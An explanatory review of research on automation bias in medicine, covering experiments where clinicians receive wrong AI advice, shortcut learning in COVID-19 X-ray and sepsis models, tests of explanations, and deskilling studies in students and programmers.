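Laboratory volunteers seldom know the task well, so they have little expertise to protect them from a faulty aid. To test whether expertise helps, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers and attach advice that is wrong for some of them. Researchers can isolate the harm by comparing accuracy on the same cases with and without the wrong advice, as in the 2003 electrocardiogram experiment that Cabitza cited. If they instead compare cases that had right advice with cases that had wrong advice, the difference combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and one set of cases may also be harder than the other.

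### Radiologists and a simulated aid

In the best-known modern experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

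| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are large, but they don't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions. The researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without the AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the radiologists who graded a mammogram wrongly after a wrong suggestion might have done so anyway.

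A Swedish experiment shows why studies of wrong advice need to measure accuracy without advice too. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students, who had to choose between a normal ear and two kinds of ear disease. The participants judged all the photographs first without advice, then with invented AI probabilities that favoured the wrong diagnosis on three of them. Without advice, they got 41% right on those three and 67% on the other 18. With it, they got 25% and 83%. The wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The gap between images with right and wrong advice was 58 points, partly because the three images were harder to begin with.

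In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less at these cases when the AI had flagged nothing. This suggests that many of the omission errors were the weak form of automation bias, which most of the flight-simulator experiments couldn't identify. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

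### Physicians trained in AI literacy

Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a suggestion on every mammogram, whereas the doctors studied in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, could choose whether to look at a language model's suggestions. Their randomised trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

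Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. The researchers planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning, including the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) overall and 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6) on the leading diagnosis alone. According to the trial's entry on MedPath,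 the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9.

The averages cover all six cases, including the three on which both groups were offered sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three, the loss there was about 28 points per case. That figure understates the effect on physicians who read the bad advice, because it includes some who didn't consult the model.

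But the control group received good advice rather than none, which may account for part of the 14-point difference. The trial therefore doesn't show that physicians would have done better without the model. Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but that doesn't show the course was useless. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a trial with no untrained physicians can't estimate the effect of training.

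It is also unclear how much the source of the advice matters. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In Klingbeil's cooperation game, by contrast, only the AI label had a significant effect. Physicians may defer to advice in general, in which case some apparent automation bias is not specific to automation.

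### When the software makes its own mistakes

Planted errors may be unlike the mistakes that real software makes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on MRI scans. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. For half of the scans, the program had raised at least one false alarm in routine use.

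With the program, overall sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The false alarms mainly affected the three least experienced readers. They rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for these spots 21 times with the program, up from 9 without it.

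Some of that deference may have come from legal caution rather than a misjudgement of the scan. Two radiologists said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. The number of unnecessary follow-ups therefore doesn't show whether readers believed the program or feared a lawsuit.

Doctors also make some of the aid's mistakes independently, so a diagnosis that matches wrong advice does not by itself show over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background and the doctors never saw its suggestions.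 The doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small and a substantial effect remains possible.

The doctors did better overall with the assistant. They could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. The assistant helped most on the hardest quarter of the cases, but on the easiest quarter accuracy was 7.7 points lower with it. The researchers defined difficulty by how well the unaided doctors had done, so chance probably exaggerates the difference between hard and easy cases. The study lists the assistant's maker among its affiliations.

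### How often the aid must err before doctors do better alone

Hedman's experiment measured both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, so it allows a calculation of the net effect. Right advice raised accuracy from 67% to 83% on 18 images. Wrong advice lowered it from 41% to 25% on three. For an average participant,

18 × 0.16 − 3 × 0.16 = 2.4 more images right out of 21,

or about 11 percentage points, which matches the reported rise in overall accuracy from 64% to 75%.

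Suppose the aid had been wrong more often. Let *q* be the share of cases on which it is wrong, *G* the gain in accuracy when it is right and *H* the loss when it is wrong. Clinicians break even when the gains equal the losses:

(1 − *q*) × *G* = *q* × *H*, so *q* = *G* / (*G* + *H*)

With *G* and *H* both at 16 points, the break-even error rate is 50%. The paper also gives counts of individual decisions, which conflict with its reported accuracies. Based on those counts, right advice produces a gain of only about 11 points, which lowers the break-even rate to 39%.

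In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of these decisions, and the errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. They were much more likely to give up a right answer if they thought a source supported the model's wrong one.

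| Study and source of the figures | Change when advice was right | Change when advice was wrong | Advice actually wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues, reported accuracies | +16 points | −16 points | 14% | 50% |
| Hedman and colleagues, decision counts | +11 points | −17 points | 14% | 39% |
| Chanda and colleagues, decision counts | +16 points | −18 points | 12.5% | 47% |

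In both studies, the aid could have given wrong advice about three times as often before the physicians would have done better without it. In Madrid, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations (38%), yet doctors still included the right diagnosis among their three more often than without it. The result for their first diagnosis alone was inconclusive.

The break-even rate treats every error as equally serious, so it is not a safe limit for a hospital to adopt. If losing a correct diagnosis does *k* times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the formula becomes *G* / (*G* + *kH*). With Hedman's reported accuracies and *k* = 6, the break-even rate is 14%, the same rate at which that aid was wrong.

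The break-even rate also depends on which cases the aid gets wrong. On Hedman's three hard images, participants' unaided accuracy was relatively low, and wrong advice reduced it by about 39% of its unaided level. The same proportional loss on images as easy as the other 18 would have been 26 percentage points, giving a break-even rate of 38%. The formula also assumes that clinicians would keep deferring as before. Doctors would probably trust an aid less if they noticed that it was wrong on 40% of cases, but they would need someone to tell them when it was wrong.

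### Whether experience protects

Several studies, including Kim's of trainees and Dratsch's of inexperienced radiologists, found that novices follow wrong advice more readily. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, students' accuracy fell by 9.6% when the AI was wrong, compared with 4.3% for qualified radiographers.

But experts may score higher than novices after wrong advice only because they would have scored higher without it. In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors, those with at least 11 years in practice, fell from 56% to 36% correct on the three images with wrong advice. Medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The doctors kept a larger share of their correct answers, about two-thirds against half, but lost at least as many percentage points (20 against 18). These results contradict the paper's statement that the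 most experienced doctors "were not misled" by the wrong suggestions, though the differences are imprecise because that group had only 34 doctors and there were only three images.

For judgements on a numerical scale, researchers can measure deference more finely. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate:

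weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how much 28 pathology experts relied on AI advice when estimating the percentage of cancerous cells in an image. In a simple measure of reliance, a pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The study used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. More experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of consultations they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

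Relying less on an aid can also lead to errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the oesophagus, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, even though the AI's suggestion was correct. Non-experts were more likely to use correct advice to fix an error.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior trainees. When they rejected the recommendation, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior trainees in 14 of 30, and junior trainees in only 8 of 48. Professors therefore rejected the AI's advice at a higher rate than senior trainees but were no better at choosing when to reject it,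 though the numbers are small.

Experience seems to partly protect clinicians against wrong advice, mainly because experts know more and defer to it less. There is weaker evidence that they are better at telling good advice from bad.

### Planted errors and real patients

Advice was wrong on 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment and on half of the cases given to Qazi's treatment group. Many aids in use are wrong less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists lost accuracy in 32 readings, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. An aid that is rarely wrong can do little harm in total, even if people sometimes follow its errors.

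An aid that is accurate overall can still raise mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. If a program checked scans from 1,000 people, caught 19 of the 20 with an aneurysm and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 980, it would raise 19 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false. A radiologist using it would see a larger share of wrong advice among the positive results than participants in most of these experiments did.

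Written cases and photographs also leave out much of a consultation. A doctor with a real patient can repeat an examination, order a test or notice that a treatment isn't working, and so catch an error after first accepting it. But the doctor may also be tired or have less time to check.

Trials with patients measure all of these effects together. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI missed them, but AI support clearly increased detection overall.

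The language models in these trials are also out of date. There are now much stronger models than ChatGPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout, the model that generated the advice in Chanda's study. The trials still show what doctors do with wrong advice, but not how often a current model would give it.

### Why a more accurate aid does not settle the question

People may check a more accurate aid less, but Hedman's figures put a limit on how far this can cancel the benefit of its greater accuracy. Participants received wrong advice on 14% of cases, and it lowered their accuracy on those cases by 16 percentage points, a loss of about 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. They got 41% of such images right alone, so complete deference could have lowered their accuracy on them by at most 41 points. An aid that was wrong on fewer than 5.6% of similar cases would therefore have caused a smaller total loss, even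 if nobody ever questioned it. If its errors fell only on cases that every doctor would have got right alone, the threshold would be 2.3%.

So accuracy can eventually outweigh complacency, but doctors may still not make full use of it. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Chanda's physicians gained a good deal from their model, but their accuracy of 82.6% was still below the model's 87.5% on the same decisions.

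These results favour letting the aid decide if only average accuracy matters. But hospitals usually keep a doctor in charge partly to catch the aid's mistakes. In Chanda's study, the model contradicted a physician's right answer with a wrong one in 48 cases, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 of them. If they had always deferred to the model, they would have got those 31 wrong too. Whether those extra errors are acceptable depends on which patients they affect and how badly, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

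## Audits of learned models and tests of explanations

Average accuracy misleads most when an aid's mistakes cluster in one kind of case. Learned models are prone to clustered mistakes because training rewards any pattern that predicts the right answers in the training data, even one unrelated to the problem. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model that has learned a shortcut works only while the pattern holds. The pneumonia model's asthma rule is similar, though it predicted accurately and was wrong only as a guide to admission.

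Suppose the fracture aid, which is right on 90 of 100 films, is right on 78 of the 80 from the hospital's main X-ray machine but only 12 of the 20 from a portable one. A reader who is right on 80% of films from either machine would get 16 of the portable films right without the aid. If the reader deferred to the aid on the main machine's films and ignored it on the portable ones, 94 answers would be right, against 90 for deferring every time. But a reader who knows only the aid's overall accuracy has no reason to treat the portable films differently. The aid displays every answer the same way, and a confidence score may not help, because the shortcut behind a wrong answer can also produce high confidence in it.

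### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published models that seemed to detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where they lost half of their predictive performance.

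The cause was probably how developers had assembled the training data. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from a public collection gathered from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore separated infected from uninfected patients perfectly.

To find out which differences the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained another kind of network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients until they resembled those of infected ones. This network made the lungs hazier,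 a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the letters and the borders.

Neither method proves that a letter changed a diagnosis, so the researchers edited the X-rays. Pasting in a side marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because technicians had positioned patients differently in the two collections.

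A developer who tested such a model on new images from the same two collections would have found nothing wrong, since the letters were just as informative there. A doctor at a single hospital would have been no more able to notice the problem. Even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning in their Spanish test data and concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That conclusion is less certain than the measured loss of half, because they did not work out how much each surviving shortcut contributed.

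Few such models seem to have become usable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review, conducted a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The pipeline is a free tool for screening image collections before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) similarly built networks that each detect a particular shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation seems to help, although a collection can pass these tests and still contain a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

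### A sepsis alarm

The software company Epic Systems built a sepsis alarm into its electronic health records, and hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when researchers found that it performed poorly. Every 15 minutes, it scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at their own hospital, the University of Michigan's. The model had a 0.63 probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

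Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67%.

Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures came from how each side defined success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

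The choice of onset may also explain why users had not found the fault. The original model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who ordered them on suspicion could raise the patient's score, and might then have taken an alert as confirmation. Doctors could see the false alarms, but missed cases triggered no alert, so counting them required every patient's records.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, but to find each of those patients, clinicians would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays. The researchers studied the model's scores, not how clinicians used them, so the 1,709 misses are not omission errors by doctors. Clinicians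 may have recognised many of these cases without an alert.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits across four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same ranking measure and beat the original at every site. But at a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

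The new version did worst at the two sites made up only of large specialist centres. The original also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Good average performance across hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform at any one of them.

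The reported result also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model's result was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The share of its warnings that were correct also fell, from 14.5% to 4%. The lower figures are closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether to act on a particular score.

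### Transparent models and apartment prices

These audits relied on thousands of records or on edited images, which a doctor assessing one patient doesn't have. Explanations are supposed to let users spot the same faults case by case. Some developers build a model simple enough to read, and others attach an explanation to each output of a more complex model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its full formula or only its prediction. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

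Anyone shown the formula could read its flaw, which was that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

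Seeing the two-fact formula helped people guess what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the opaque eight-fact model, even though everyone would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the numbers overlooked the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its predictions. When the fourth experiment showed the model from the start again, the disadvantage returned, except among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone who saw the warning also corrected the model more.

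These results fit an explanation based on attention better than one based on trust. However, they come from one kind of model and from laypeople who were paid the same whether or not they caught errors. A valuer who used the same formula every day might soon learn to distrust how it handles bathrooms.

### Clinicians shown biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians received written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

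The clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI advice, was 73.0%. Six more cases came with advice, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

| AI advice | Change from baseline, no heatmap | Change from baseline, with heatmap |
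|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers made the fault as visible as they could. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap that highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs, where pneumonia would be. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the model. Without heatmaps, most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

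A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which features in those areas it used or why they affected the prediction. When a heatmap highlights an irrelevant area, a clinician has to be able to read the map well enough to notice, and then discount a prediction that may still seem plausible for an elderly patient.

In the study, heatmaps reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, is too wide to show whether they help. At the top of that range they would have removed nearly two-thirds of the harm, and at the bottom they would have added to it. The break-even formula from the experiments with wrong advice implies that, without heatmaps, clinicians would do better alone if the aid behaved like the biased models on more than about 20% of cases. With heatmaps, the threshold is about 33%, but the uncertainty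 about their effect makes that difference unreliable.

### The white-box paradox

Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI*, describes Cabitza's white-box paradox as excessive trust that arises because an aid's logic appears intelligible or well justified, whether or not its advice is correct. If so, people would be expected to follow wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation. This is a stronger claim than that explanations fail to help.

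Jabbour's experiment does not support this, since clinicians did slightly better with the heatmaps when the model was biased. In the apartment experiments, a readable model did make errors harder to correct, but probably not because participants trusted it more. Participants in the first experiment reported a little more confidence in the readable two-fact model than in the opaque eight-fact one, but they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

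In a more direct test, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI gave advice that the researchers had arranged to be right exactly half the time, and about half the participants also saw how the car's features had influenced the advice. On average, participants gave up about one correct answer after wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers after right advice, so the AI's advice made them slightly less accurate.

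Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct answers, which is consistent with the paradox. But among participants with similar trust in the AI and similar views of who was responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer correct answers. Some of them may have used the explanations to find errors.

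The evidence is weakest on the link to the explanations themselves. Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random, but they measured perceived transparency and trust with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it more favourably to justify doing so. The direct correlation between receiving an explanation and giving up correct answers was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra mistakes in twelve decisions. In a sample of 200, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

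Perceived transparency was also linked about equally strongly to switching towards right answers and towards wrong ones. This suggests that explanations that seemed transparent were persuasive whether or not the answer was right. Persuasive explanations improve decisions when the aid is usually right and worsen them when it is usually wrong, but they don't help people tell how reliable the aid is.

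Fregosi's group also found that misleading explanations made decisions worse even though the AI's recommendations were accurate. She calls this the XAI (explainable AI) halo effect. People evidently respond to an explanation's content as well as to the answer it accompanies. Her group is now testing displays that present arguments for two rival diagnoses instead of one.

### When explanations help

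Explanations improved accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), but all the advice in that study was correct, so any explanation that made people agree with the aid more often would have raised accuracy. The study therefore shows that explanations can reduce under-reliance, but it can't show whether they prevent over-reliance.

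Explanations may add little to the benefit of a useful aid. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a map of what had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, and the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

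Confidence scores are a simpler kind of explanation with a clearer use. In another study by Fregosi's group, scores that matched the AI's accuracy led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations and accept more right ones. High confidence scores for wrong answers had the opposite effect. This is a serious limitation because, with shortcut learning, scores that match accuracy well at one hospital may match it badly at the next.

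Explanations have worked better for people looking for faults in a model than for people diagnosing patients. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find suspicious features, then ran experiments to confirm them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own formula to work out which apartments would make it fail. Both teams could examine many cases and had no immediate decision to make. A doctor who saw one of the COVID-19 maps that happened to highlight the lungs would have been wrongly reassured. DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using these models in clinics. Their evidence supports requiring it for audits, but Jabbour's results are a reason not to rely on clinicians to audit models at the bedside.

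### Wrong answers from language models

A chatbot gives its answer and explanation together in fluent text. A student who is guessing may hesitate or contradict themselves, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Readers therefore have to judge the content itself, which is hard if they asked because they didn't know the answer.

In Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, the control group rejected only a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers and about an eighth of its right ones, so a rejection was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. If half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, as in these experiments, about 62% of rejections at those rates would be of wrong answers, compared with 50% if people rejected answers at random. For participants who received payment and feedback, the share would be about 84%.

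Physicians in Chanda's study did better, keeping about two-thirds of the right answers that the language model contradicted. But they had worked out an answer before seeing the model's, which many chatbot users never do. Cited sources also misled some of the physicians. A citation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also persuade people who misread it, much as in the white-box paradox.

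Catching errors also becomes less efficient as they become rarer. If a chatbot were wrong on 5% of questions and people rejected answers at the control group's rates, about 92% of their rejections would discard a right answer. At the rates of the group with payment and feedback, 78% still would. People could avoid most of these mistaken rejections by checking doubtful answers first, but most of their checks would confirm that the answer was right.

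## Experiments that take the aid away

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may still be able to work out the right one alone. To test this, experimenters take the aid away and compare people who used it earlier with people who did not.

If the aided group does worse, its members may have lost the skill (deskilling), failed to develop it (upskilling inhibition), or had it but made less effort without the aid. The final score doesn't show which of these happened. A test at the start shows whether people had a skill to lose, and the number of questions they skip at the end gives some idea of their effort.

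### A puzzle after eight months

*Can more help be worse?*, by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf, describes the puzzle experiment that Carr used. Thirty people each solved nine puzzles that had the same structure as Missionaries and Cannibals but used blue and yellow balls instead of people. Half were helped by having forbidden moves greyed out, while the others got an error message if they tried one.

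Van Nimwegen and colleagues found no significant early advantage for the helped group, although Carr wrote that it started faster. After about four puzzles, both groups were finishing in the fewest possible moves. In a quiz afterwards, they were about equally good at judging whether a move led towards the solution. But all 15 people who had worked without help could identify the puzzle's central rule, compared with 9 of the 15 who had been helped.

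Eight months later, 14 of the 30 participants came back, seven from each group. Those who had learned without help took an average of 432 seconds to solve their first puzzle, and those who had learned with help took 778. In eight minutes with a real Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, the unhelped group solved it 4.1 times on average and the helped group 1.4 times. These estimates are uncertain with so few people, and the difference in time on the first puzzle would not be significant on an ordinary two-sided test. The helped group also caught up on the original puzzle after solving it once.

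Both groups had gone eight months without practice, and the helped group seems to have forgotten more. But its members had played perfectly only while the forbidden moves were greyed out, so they may never have had the full skill. The result also suggests that a test straight after practice can miss some of the damage.

### Practice problems and exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

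The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had either an open chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guided tutor based on the same model. The guided tutor's instructions were to give hints but not the full answer, and they included the solution to each problem and common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score |
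|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

In relative terms, practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor. On the unaided exam, scores were 17% lower after the open chatbot, a loss of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10). The guided tutor made no significant difference to exam scores, despite the larger gain in practice.

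The open chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its errors do not appear to have taught students faulty methods. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues report that the chatbot's errors of reasoning lowered scores on the practice problems but had no significant effect on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that students had mostly copied answers without working through them.

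If so, a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily have taught them more. In the researchers' statistical model, an open chatbot that never erred would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, as much as the guided tutor did. Its estimated effect on exam scores is still slightly negative, but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Students are less likely here to have tried less hard once the AI was taken away, because the exam counted towards their grades. Most likely, students who copied answers learned less from the practice. However, those who had used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor wrongly believed that it had improved their exam results. Surveys that ask people whether AI helps them learn could therefore overstate its benefits.

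### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked whether the same thing happens to people who already work in a field. They gave 52 software engineers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half the engineers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without the assistant. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

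The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked alone, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI users had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference, although four of the 26 engineers working alone ran out of time on the second task. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging, or finding faults in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

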